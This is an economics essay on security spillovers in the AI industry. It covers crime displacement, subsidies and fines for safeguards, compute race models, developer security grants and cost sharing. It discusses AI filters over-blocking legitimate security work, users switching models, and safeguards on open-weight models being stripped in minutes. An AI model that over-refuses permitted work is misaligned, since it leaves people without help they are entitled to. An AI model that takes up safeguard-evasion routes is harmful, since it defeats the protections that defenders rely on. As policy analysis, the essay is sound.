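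Still, any large effect is surprising, because five years after LoJack entered a market only about 2% of cars there had it. An individual thief could more or less ignore a 2% risk, but the risk adds up for a chop shop, which takes many stolen cars apart for their parts. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one, and the signal leads the police to the shop. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops.

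Owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the benefit. The rest went to everybody else who parked in the city, through fewer thefts. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional device brought society benefits worth about fifteen times its cost. They also found little change in other crimes, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to them.

From 2001, Ford installed LoJack tracking devices free in selected new models in four Mexican states. Its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars had LoJack. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, offsetting 18% of the reduction. There was no clear sign that thieves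 turned to other models, perhaps because they were stealing to order for parts.

The size of the displacement is uncertain. In the 2008 version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that most of the prevented thefts had reappeared in neighbouring states. Burglar alarms, which homeowners advertise with signs and stickers, may displace more crime than LoJack did in Mexico. In *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt found that burglary rates fell only slightly as alarms spread. If alarms protect the homes that have them, some burglars must be moving on to other homes. Even so, Collett-Schmitt thought alarms probably did more good than harm.

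An AI filter that refuses a request is like a burglar alarm with a sign in the window. The user learns at once that this model won't help and can try another. Quiet monitoring of accounts is more like LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, because a user can't easily tell which developers are watching or how closely. LoJack worked partly because thieves risked prison and couldn't tell which cars had it. But a misuser of AI may lose only an account, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer knows that the developer isn't watching. Monitoring by one developer can therefore deter misuse of other companies' hosted models, but probably only if getting caught has consequences beyond a ban.

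### Too little protection and too much

La (2017) notes in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, citing earlier work, that helpful spillovers lead to too little investment in security and harmful ones to too much. When protection displaces attacks onto others, the size of the problem depends on how many attacks move.

Suppose a safeguard prevents attacks that would cost its owner H. A share d of these attacks moves to another developer and does the same damage there. The owner buys the safeguard when its cost c is below H, but the two developers together gain only (1 − d)H. If

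(1 − d)H < c < H

the owner buys a safeguard that leaves the pair worse off. With H = 10 and d = 0.5, the joint gain is 5. A safeguard that costs 8 then earns its owner 2 and costs the pair 3.

American LoJack is the opposite case. If the owner receives a tenth of the total benefit T, the owner buys the device only when its cost c is below 0.1T, although it is worth buying at any cost up to T. Owners therefore never install most of the devices whose total benefit would exceed their cost.

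A subsidy helps in the LoJack case but does harm in the displacement case. In the displacement case, an owner would rightly turn down a safeguard with the same H and d that costs 12. If a government pays 3 of the cost, the owner pays only 9 and buys it. The safeguard brings the two developers a combined benefit of 5, so the subsidy creates a net loss of 7.

Displacement can also lead to an arms race. Suppose developers A and B each lose 10 to attacks, and a filter costing 3 moves half of its buyer's attacks to the other developer without stopping any. If A buys the filter, its total cost falls to 8 and B's rises to 15. B then buys one too, so each developer again loses 10 to attacks but also pays 3 for its filter, for a total of 13. Neither will drop its filter, because doing so alone would raise its total cost to 15.

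Harm to the public can reverse the result. The safeguard that costs 8 may even deserve a subsidy if it prevents attacks that would also have cost the public 20. Before paying for a safeguard, a government therefore needs to know how much harm the safeguard prevents and how much it shifts elsewhere.

### Do misusers switch between models?

There is evidence that some people who misuse AI use several models. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it was increasingly disrupting such people. An influence operation that probably came from Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be another company's video model. Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also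 confirmed that Anthropic had recently flagged an actor that OpenAI had disrupted earlier. In the February 2026 edition of its report, OpenAI added that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

The Russian and Chinese operations used models together, which isn't displacement. The Russian operation needed one model to write the prompts and another to make the videos. This dependence could make a single developer's safeguards more valuable, because blocking one step may hold up the rest. OpenAI described the Russian operation as a repeat offender, so it had evidently returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. The actor that both companies flagged is better evidence of switching, but it may have been using both models from the start.

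The best-documented switch after a block is still the one by Hugging Face's investigators, who were defenders.

Threat reports can show that a certain kind of misuse happens and that some people have access to several models, but they can't show how often people switch from one developer's model to another's, because each developer sees only its own users. A user who gives up after a ban looks the same to the developer as one who moves to a competitor, since activity on the account stops in both cases. The competitor sees a new account and doesn't know that another developer banned its owner.

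More data from one developer won't solve this. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a much larger sample than the usual handful of case studies. But as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Published cases are also chosen because they are unusual. WDBO reported that Anthropic described the cases in one of its reports as the most notable and novel it had found, rather than typical misuse.

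Evidence from outside the developers is indirect. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes their users towards settings that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organization had prohibited. The survey suggests that a ban doesn't end demand, but it is weak evidence of how many criminals switch models, since criminals may be more determined than office workers.

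### If another model will do it anyway

If attackers do switch, it might seem pointless for a developer to block something that another model will do. Anthropic applies a version of this argument to Claude Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but it doesn't aim to block all vulnerability finding. Anthropic reasons that if many models can already find a flaw, letting Fable find it too mainly helps the people who will fix it. The company still blocks Fable from automatically writing code to exploit flaws.

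The argument depends on several premises:

1. The other model is about as good at the dangerous task.
2. Attackers know about it and can get it at little cost or risk.
3. The other model will remain available with equally weak safeguards.
4. Blocking the request has no benefit apart from stopping that attacker.

The first two are matters of degree. Suppose 100 people would each do 10 units of harm with a developer's model if it had no filter. The filter stops all of them from using it. If a share s switches to another model and does harm h with it, the filter prevents

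100 × (10 − s × h)

If everyone switches to the other model and it is just as good, the filter prevents no harm. If 60 of 100 users switch and the other model lets each of them do 7 units of harm instead of 10, the filter prevents 580 of the original 1,000 units. The filter can therefore keep more than half its value when the substitute is somewhat worse and modestly harder to reach.

A rival model can be a poor substitute for a filtered one even if it sometimes gives the same answer. In its draft scale for jailbreak severity, Anthropic gives less weight to a technique if only some of its results work and it takes an expert to pick them out. The same reasoning applies to a rival model that is right one time in five. An expert may do equally well with it, but a novice can't tell which answer is right. A filter on the better model may therefore stop novices even when it only inconveniences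 experts.

How easily attackers can reach the other model depends partly on whether it is open-weight. Using a hosted model requires an account, which the developer can monitor and close. Running an open-weight model requires suitable hardware and some skill, but Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that people can remove such a model's safeguards within minutes. Hardware will be less of an obstacle as smaller models improve and run on ordinary computers.

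The third premise can be circular. If A leaves a capability unblocked because B does, and B leaves it unblocked because A does, each is right about the other, but both could do better. This is the weakest-link outcome, in which neither developer provides any protection. They can escape it if the substitutes are a few hosted models whose developers can agree to tighten their safeguards together, but not if the substitute is an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

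Even then, a filter may help defenders temporarily. In the months before a competitor matches the most capable model, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws while the filter keeps attackers from doing the same. That benefit disappears once a comparable model is freely available, so developers may need to loosen some filters as well as tighten others.

The fourth premise can be wrong in either direction. A blocked request may lead a developer to an account that is doing other harm. But the developer can no longer observe an attacker who leaves for an open-weight model, and might have learned more by watching quietly for another week.

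The argument is strongest for a narrow task that free tools already perform well, and weak for a new capability that only one or two hosted models have. Most cases fall in between, and there the answer depends on s, which nobody has measured.

### Legitimate users and small firms

Filters also stop people who mean no harm. Anthropic includes a "safety margin" in Fable's filters, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and this margin is larger than for earlier models. It says it still blocks a large fraction of requests it considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. It also intends to block penetration testing, in which companies hire hackers to test their defences, until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

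Because attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks come from innocent users. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a million requests include 100 malicious ones. A filter that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones would stop 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 200 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

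When a safeguard blocks legitimate work, the developer bears part of the burden, since frustrated customers may leave. The rest falls on other people, including some who have no contract with the developer. For example, a hospital's patients may suffer if its security team can't get help with a flaw.

A close substitute reduces this burden too, because legitimate users who are blocked can switch to it. But switching is often harder for them than for attackers. An employer may have approved only one model or may forbid staff to send confidential code to another provider, whereas an attacker can ignore such rules. A filter that barely slows attackers may therefore still delay the people who defend against them.

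Strict safeguards can burden smaller developers if governments or large customers require them of everyone. Much of the cost of security is fixed, since a company needs a monitoring team and secure servers whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. A requirement that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The small developer may have to leave the market, which its larger competitors may welcome.

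Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but an exemption may create a weak link. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Gomes notes that rules based on training scale miss much of what happens with smaller open-weight models, which people can modify and run on ordinary computers. If one of these models can do a dangerous task, attackers can use it no matter how well larger models are protected.

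A free filter can ease this conflict. A small developer that can't afford to build its own may still be able to install and run someone else's, which raises the lowest level of protection at much less cost to that developer.

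## Subsidies and fines: how large and for whom

A free filter is a subsidy in kind. A government could also pay developers to install filters, or fine the ones that don't. In the airline model, where each airline that screens makes screening more worthwhile for the others, the payments can be small, and most airlines may not need one.

### The smallest subsidy that works

Take n identical airlines, none of which screens its bags. As before, screening costs c, a bomb causes a loss of L, p is an unprotected airline's own risk, and X(n,0) is the loss that a protected one still expects from the others. Now a government offers one airline a subsidy G. If the airline screens, its expected cost is

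c + X(n,0) − G

If it doesn't, its expected cost is

pL + (1 − p)X(n,0)

Taking X(n,0) from both and rearranging, Kunreuther and Heal find the smallest subsidy that makes screening worthwhile:

G = c − p[L − X(n,0)]

The term after the minus sign is the amount an airline saves by screening when no other airline screens. The subsidy covers the rest of the screening cost, so an airline needs no subsidy if its saving is at least as large as the cost.

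With ten airlines, p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185, X(10,0) is 95.67. Screening saves an airline 180.87, which is 4.13 less than it costs, so the subsidy G is 4.13. (Strictly, it must be slightly more, because at exactly 4.13 the airline is indifferent.) Subsidizing all ten airlines costs 41.3 and lowers each airline's expected cost, not counting the subsidy, from 276.5 to 185, a total saving of 915.

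A fine of 4.13 for not screening has the same effect on each airline's decision as the 4.13 subsidy for screening, because both change the difference in cost between the two choices by the same amount. With the subsidy, the government pays 41.3 in total and each airline pays 180.87 for screening. With the fine, each airline pays the full 185, and the government neither pays nor collects anything because every airline screens.

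Subsidies and fines also differ in practice. An airline that wants a subsidy will volunteer proof that it screens, whereas an airline that faces a fine would rather hide that it doesn't. A subsidy also makes the business more attractive, while a fine may push out a firm that is barely profitable.

Either way, the government must know the cost of screening quite accurately, because G is a small difference between two large numbers. If screening cost 3% more than the government thought, an airline would need 9.68, more than twice the amount based on the government's estimate. Firms know their costs better than the government does, and a firm that hopes for a subsidy has a reason to exaggerate them.

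### Paying a few firms to move the rest

Offering 4.13 to everyone wastes most of the money. Once one airline screens, there is one less source of dangerous bags, so screening is worth slightly more to the next airline. Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives these amounts:

| Other airlines that already screen | What screening saves an airline | Subsidy needed at a cost of 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180.87 | 4.13 |
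| 1 | 182.90 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 184.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 187.03 | None |

A government that pays the airlines one at a time therefore spends 4.13 on the first, 2.10 on the second and 0.05 on the third, after which the other seven screen without payment. The total is about 6.3 instead of 41.3. The government can stop paying once all ten airlines screen, because screening is then worth 200 to each of them.

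Tipping occurs when protection by a few parties makes it worthwhile for the rest to protect themselves. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) call a group that can tip the others a critical coalition. The smallest critical coalition in the ten-airline example has three members. Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest coalition is also the cheapest, so a government can't save money by paying smaller amounts to more firms.

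In principle, the government might not even have to spend the 6.3. It could promise three airlines to cover any shortfall if too few of the others screened. If the three believed the promise, they would screen, the other seven would follow, and the government would pay nothing. Under any such scheme, however, airlines might delay screening in the hope of being among the three.

Tipping is cheap in this example because a bomb, unlike a computer virus, can strike only once. In a network of ten computers with the same four numbers, a firewall is worth only 77.5 to its buyer when nobody else has one, so the first buyer would need a subsidy of 107.5. Even when eight of the other nine computers have firewalls, the risk from the remaining one lowers the value of a firewall to 180, which is 5 less than it costs. The smallest critical coalition therefore has nine of the ten owners, and subsidizing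 them in turn costs 562. That is still a good bargain because the ten owners save about 5,050 in total, but subsidizing nine owners is hardly different from subsidizing all ten.

Government reactions to AI failures resemble the computer case, so a trade body trying to prevent new restrictions on the industry might have to pay nearly every developer.

### When tipping fails

Tipping can't work if screening costs more than pL, which is 200 in the example. Suppose it costs 240. Even if the other nine airlines screen, the tenth needs a subsidy of 40. Every airline is in the same position, so the government has to pay a total of at least 400, and keep paying for as long as the cost stays that high. An airline that expects no others to screen would need a subsidy of 59.1.

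The subsidy may still be worth paying. If all ten airlines screen at a cost of 240 each, each saves 36.5, because it would lose 276.5 if none screened. The government could recover the 400 by taxing each airline 40, and each would still be 36.5 better off. The same arithmetic applies to schemes that developers finance themselves. A credible fine of just over 59.1 would also get every airline to screen, without any public money. If screening costs more than 276.5, it costs the airlines more than it saves them, and only harm to other people can justify making them do it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a higher fine for that case.

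Tipping also fails when safeguards work like vaccines, so that one developer's protection reduces the others' need for their own. Filters against jailbreaks may work this way. If a government pays a few developers to find and fix jailbreaks, the rest may cut back their own testing. The subsidy still improves safeguards at the developers that receive it, but the government shouldn't count on others following their example.

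Even when one firm's protection encourages others to protect themselves, firms may doubt that the others will keep it up. *Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game* (Zhuang and Bier, 2005) studies firms that sometimes fail to buy protection by mistake. In its example of 2,000 firms, a firm is willing to protect itself as long as fewer than 1,200 others go without. If a third party gives 800 firms free protection, at most 1,199 others can go without, so every remaining firm will buy protection unless it makes a mistake. With a smaller programme, enough mistakes could still lead the rest to give up protection.

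How much this matters depends on how many members can lapse before protection stops being worthwhile for the rest. In the ten-airline example, an airline still gains from screening if six of the other nine have dropped out, but in the ten-computer network, a single lapse means a firewall is no longer worth its cost to anyone else.

AI developers can't easily see their rivals' internal safeguards. A subsidy for monitoring models during tests will influence other developers only if they have some evidence that the monitoring exists, perhaps from an auditor.

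Some firms don't care enough about the future. Protection costs money now and prevents a loss that may come much later, so the decision depends on a firm's discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future money. Zhuang and Bier assume that attacks reach a firm at random times, at an average rate λ. If the loss is L and the discount rate is r, the expected loss is worth

L/(1 + r/λ)

in today's money. In their example, L is 1,000, protection costs 10, and each firm suffers a direct attack about once in a hundred years. A firm that faced no contagion would buy protection unless its discount rate was above 99% a year. If 1,200 other firms have no protection, and each attack on one of them has a 1% chance of spreading to the firm, protection is worthwhile only at discount rates between about 2% and 73%.

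The lower limit is odd, since it means that very patient firms don't protect themselves either. It arises because the model counts only the first attack on each firm. A patient firm expects an attack to reach it through others sooner or later, so protection only postpones the loss. That reasoning doesn't fit AI developers, which can suffer repeated breaches. The upper limit is more relevant to them. A start-up with a year's cash left, or a laboratory that thinks everything depends on its next release, may behave as though its discount rate were very high. Its neglect then makes protection less worthwhile for more patient firms.

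If a government can afford to protect only one or two firms, its choice can affect how many others protect themselves. Suppose that of five developers, E protects itself once one other does, D once two others do, C once three do, B once four do, and A never does without payment. If the government pays for E's protection, nobody follows, because D is waiting for two. If it pays for A's, E follows, then D, C and B. Zhuang and Bier call this chain cascading, and advise giving free protection to the firms least likely to follow the others' example.

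But their advice assumes that protection costs the same to provide to any firm. If A is reluctant because its costs are high, paying for its protection may use up the budget. The advice also gives every developer a reason to appear reluctant, once they know that the least willing gets the money.

When a third party can protect firms more cheaply than they can protect themselves, it may not need to choose which ones to protect. Zhuang and Bier could not prove it, but their numerical results suggest that total costs are then lowest if the third party protects every firm. Filters that work on other developers' models might qualify, because copying a filter costs much less than building one.

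### A race for AI

All of this assumes that subsidizing protection increases it. AI developers need computing power (compute) to make models both safer and more capable, so cheap compute could be used for either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between firms for a prize that only one can win. Each firm divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, in which case no firm gets the prize and every firm suffers a further loss.

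Two equations describe what a firm gets for its compute:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a model safe as the model becomes more capable.

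When the firms are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, its safety falls by 16%, because the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety work increases it. A subsidy for compute therefore makes a disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

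Nobody has established which case applies to today's leading models. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as model size increased. But those models were far weaker than current ones, and harmlessness in conversation is only part of avoiding a disaster.

A government can also subsidise compute for only one firm. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may instead intensify the race. The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed value. A firm that values having advanced AI sooner for its own sake will keep spending on performance even without rivals. The government would also in effect be choosing the winner, which has drawbacks that the model leaves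 out.

A moderate subsidy can lead to more safety when it goes to the firm that worries less about disasters. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, one firm regards a disaster as twice as bad as the other does, and halving the price of compute for the less worried firm gives more safety than halving it for the more worried one at every value of θ they show. If the more worried firm gets the subsidy, its rival sacrifices safety to keep up. If the less worried firm gets it, that firm gains a lead and can compete a little less hard, while the more worried firm is unwilling to sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

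This happens under many of the conditions they tried, but not all. When they made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidizing the careful firm was better at high values of θ. They also considered firms that disagree about how hard safety is, in a version where only the winner can cause a disaster. If the disagreement is large enough, the subsidy should go to the firm that thinks safety is hard, since the other firm will put little effort into safety. All these results come from solving the model on a computer for selected values, so they are not proofs.

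Jensen and colleagues and Zhuang and Bier both find reasons to subsidize the firm one would least like to reward, but their reasons differ. In Zhuang and Bier's model, a firm can't use free protection for anything else, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' race model, it can use subsidized compute to try to win. Without a decent estimate of θ and of how each firm would respond, a government that subsidizes compute can't even be confident that the subsidy improves safety.

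### A model provider and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at a more ordinary problem, in which one provider supplies a model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions, and an accident might be bad advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for sales.

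Only the firms lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice. The provider cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it doesn't receive the whole benefit. To use invented figures, suppose that extra training costs $6 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten firms. If bargaining gives the provider half of the benefit, it receives $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The firms together would willingly pay the other $1 million, but each negotiates alone and nobody collects contributions from all of them.

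In Tsoy's model, if the firms pay by subscription and still do some training of their own, the provider's level of safety training is a fraction

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

of the level that would maximize the industry's profit. The provider's bargaining power is φ, and ρ describes how well its training carries over to the firms' particular tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the provider does a quarter of what would be best for the industry. It does even less if it charges by the amount of text processed, because such fees also discourage the firms from using the model. The firms themselves tend to do more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit, since a firm with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals.

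Tsoy compares several ways for a government to raise the level of safety:

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on profits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if the right party receives it | Rise | Needs public money |
| Audit with a minimum standard | Rises if the standard is strict enough to change what firms do | Often fall under a strict standard | The provider may leave, or firms may stop using the model |
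| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | Firms may adopt AI more slowly |

Which party the government should subsidize depends on who does the last bit of safety training. Each firm has a level of safety it wants to reach, and it does whatever training is still needed after the provider's. If the provider does more, the firms do correspondingly less, and the travel agency's chatbot is no safer than before. A subsidy to the provider then only shifts training from the firms to the provider, though the provider may be able to do it at a lower cost. To make the chatbot safer, the government has to subsidize the firms, or subsidize the provider so heavily that the firms no longer need to do any training. Auditing only the provider has the same weakness if the standard is mild.

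Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the provider and the firms. This would supply the missing million that no firm would pay alone. Fines and audits look cheaper, partly because Tsoy assumes that the auditor detects every violation at a fixed administrative cost and that nobody games the test.

The model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers accidents such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as training data increases. It is of little help with a breach like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had no part in the contract and so paid no fee that could reward better safeguards. Its main version also assumes the provider has no direct losses, whereas Anthropic had to switch off two models in June. Tsoy reports that making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results. The model's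 useful lesson about spillovers between developers is therefore limited to who cuts back when someone else receives a subsidy.

### What to pay for

A government can pay for inputs, for safeguards that somebody has verified, or for results.

Inputs such as compute and researchers' salaries are the easiest to count and to divert. A developer that already spends $30 million on safety and receives $10 million of free compute for it can move $10 million of its own safety budget to its next product. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheap compute in return for a promised level of safety, so that the subsidy would pay for a verified safeguard rather than for inputs.

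Paying for a safeguard requires someone to check that it exists and works. A developer could install a filter, pass the inspection and then loosen the filter when customers complain. An auditor could make this harder by testing the filter without notice, but could test only for attacks that someone has thought of.

A subsidy can be tied to results instead of a particular safeguard. The developer can then choose whatever works, and it is paid only if harm falls. But serious incidents are rare, so a careless developer may go a year without one by luck and still be paid. Developers also discover many of their own incidents, and a bonus for reporting none would have rewarded Anthropic for not searching its records after the Hugging Face breach.

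Much of the money may also pay for what developers would have done anyway. Suppose ten developers each receive $2 million for installing a filter, and seven of them had already planned to. The government spends $20 million and gets three additional filters, at about $6.7 million each. It could pay only for spending above each developer's previous level, but a developer that expected the scheme might hold down its spending beforehand. The savings from careful targeting in the airline calculation depend on the assumption that the government knows every airline's costs.

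Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do damage and more pleasant to use. Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model also protects a valuable asset. Tsoy's safety training can include ordinary data to keep the model useful, and the cost of that data counts as safety investment. A subsidy for safety in general would give developers a reason to relabel what they already do. It would be better to subsidize a specific safeguard with little commercial value, such as monitoring models during internal tests, because a developer is less likely to pay for it without a subsidy and an auditor can check whether it is in place.

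### Existing grants and free access

The subsidies that AI developers now offer go mainly to people who defend software. Open-source software is a particularly good candidate for subsidies because small teams maintain code that huge numbers of companies use.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists $4 million in donations announced in April: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the same figures. Anthropic had already promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language, for security and the foundation's general work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, found the news especially welcome because the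 foundation had withdrawn a National Science Foundation grant application the previous October.

Most of the support comes as credits for the developers' own models. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). According to SecurityWeek, the fund consists of credits for organizations that help maintainers, and will pay for patching known flaws, reusable scanning processes, and defences against whole classes of attack.

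OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits through a grant programme whose first recipients are the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. On another page, OpenAI puts its credits and direct support for open-source security at $17 million, which may include some of the $10 million. It also reports that 41 codebases are under review.

Larger sums go to organizations that use the models to protect their own systems. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many of them could easily have paid for their own use. After the credits run out, participants pay Anthropic $25 per million tokens (short pieces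 of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes, so the credits are partly a promotion. They may still have led to earlier repairs of widely used software, though the richest partners probably valued access to the model more than the discount.

OpenAI's biggest programme is better aimed at organizations that lack money. On 3 September the company committed $1 billion to subsidized access for water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* quotes OpenAI as saying that it will start the programme in the United States and wants recipients to use the credits within six months. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits, and technical help, to states and utilities affected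 by attacks on American water systems, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also apply, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying does not guarantee eligibility or funding.

Giving away a billion dollars in credits costs OpenAI whatever the computing costs, plus any sales it loses to customers who would otherwise have paid, rather than a billion dollars in cash. Besides credits, a water utility needs staff who can check the model's findings and repair old equipment without cutting off the water. Six months of credits could leave the utility with lasting repairs, but if it can't afford the model afterwards, it will lose its ability to find new flaws.

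Money isn't always the obstacle. Credits would not have helped Hugging Face's investigators get past the filters that blocked them in July. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocking filters, in three tiers according to their work. A defender in Hugging Face's position could benefit more from that access than from a discount.

These programmes reduce the harm that a misused model can do, but they don't pay rival developers to improve their safeguards. Governments could pay for those improvements, or for safety research that every developer can use. The US Environmental Protection Agency helped to fund Kunreuther and Heal's work on the economics, and Bulgaria's education and science ministry partly funded Tsoy's.

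On 27 August, more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks (text in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*). They ask governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act, and ask leading AI developers for "significant funding", training and hands-on support. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* noted that the letter proposes no specific amounts. The letter also doesn't suggest how governments and developers should split the cost.

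## Dividing the cost of a common defence

Developers could also pay for common defences themselves. Several of them might buy one filter together, or hire one team to look for jailbreaks in all their models, and split the bill. Besides being fair, the split has to meet two requirements, which economists call voluntary participation and budget balance. Voluntary participation means that each firm does at least as well inside the scheme as it would by leaving while the others stay. A firm whose share is too high will leave. Budget balance means that payments into the scheme cover payments out of it, so nobody else has to make up a shortfall.

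### Ways to split a bill

Suppose three developers, Small, Medium and Large, need filters of different strengths. A filter that meets Small's needs costs $6 million, one that meets Medium's costs $9 million, and one that meets Large's costs $12 million. The strongest filter does everything the weaker ones do and costs nothing to copy, so the three developers can buy one filter together for $12 million instead of three separate ones for $27 million.

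The simplest rule is equal shares, with each firm paying 4. Another is to charge in proportion to revenue. If the firms earn $1 billion, $3 billion and $6 billion, they pay 1.2, 3.6 and 7.2.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, bases each firm's share on how much that firm adds to the cost. In the calculation, firms join one at a time and each pays whatever cost it adds. Small pays 6 if it joins first, but nothing if it joins after Large, because the group already has a filter that serves it. A firm's Shapley share is its average payment over all possible orders.

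| Order of joining | Small adds | Medium adds | Large adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Medium, Large | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Small, Large, Medium | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium, Small, Large | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Medium, Large, Small | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Large, Small, Medium | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Large, Medium, Small | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Average** | **2** | **3.5** | **6.5** |

A quicker method gives the same answer. All three firms need the first $6 million of the filter, so they split that cost equally. Medium and Large split the next $3 million, and Large alone pays the last $3 million.

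- Small: 6/3 = 2
- Medium: 6/3 + 3/2 = 3.5
- Large: 6/3 + 3/2 + 3 = 6.5

With these numbers, every firm pays less than it would alone under any of the three rules. But with other numbers, equal shares and revenue shares can easily charge a firm more than its own filter would cost. If Small needed only a filter costing 3, its equal share would be 4, whereas its Shapley share would be 1. If the firm with 60% of the revenue needed only the weakest filter, its revenue share would be 7.2 for something it could buy for 6. The Shapley value avoids this problem whenever the strongest filter serves everyone. It also gives members a reason to welcome newcomers, because a fourth developer that needed only the weakest filter would lower each existing member's share by 0.5.

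Charging firms by usage, such as the number of requests each runs through the filter, gives them a reason to check fewer requests, even though doing so doesn't reduce the cost of developing the filter.

None of these rules helps the firms decide how much defence to buy. Lindahl prices, which the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed, do. Each firm pays its own marginal benefit, meaning what a little more defence would be worth to it. In the earlier total-effort example, A had $16 million at stake and B $9 million, and x units of effort, at $1 million each, worked with probability x/(x + 1). A small increase in effort is therefore worth, per unit,

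16/(x + 1)² to A and 9/(x + 1)² to B

At four units, these come to 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to the cost of a unit. So A pays 64% of the bill, or 2.56, and B pays 1.44. At these prices both firms want four units, which is also the best amount for the pair. If they split the price equally, A would want about 4.7 units and B about 3.2, so they would have to negotiate how many to buy.

### Why firms understate their benefits

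Lindahl prices work only if everyone knows what the defence is worth to each firm. A developer's potential loss includes lost sales and legal costs that outsiders can't easily check, so a developer can get a smaller bill by claiming to have little at stake.

Suppose B claims that it would lose 4 when it would actually lose 9. The two firms then buy about 3.5 units of defence, and B pays 20% of the cost, or 0.69 instead of 1.44. The chance that the defence works falls only from 80% to 78%. Taking both payments and risk into account, B is better off by 0.53 and A is worse off by 0.60. With more firms, a false claim by one of them has even less effect on the amount of defence, so the temptation to understate losses grows.

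The Shapley value has a similar weakness. If Medium claims that it needs only the weakest filter, the group still buys the strongest one for Large. Medium then gets all the protection it wants but pays 2 instead of 3.5, and Large's share rises to 8. Large can't do the same, because if it claims to need less, the group will buy a weaker filter.

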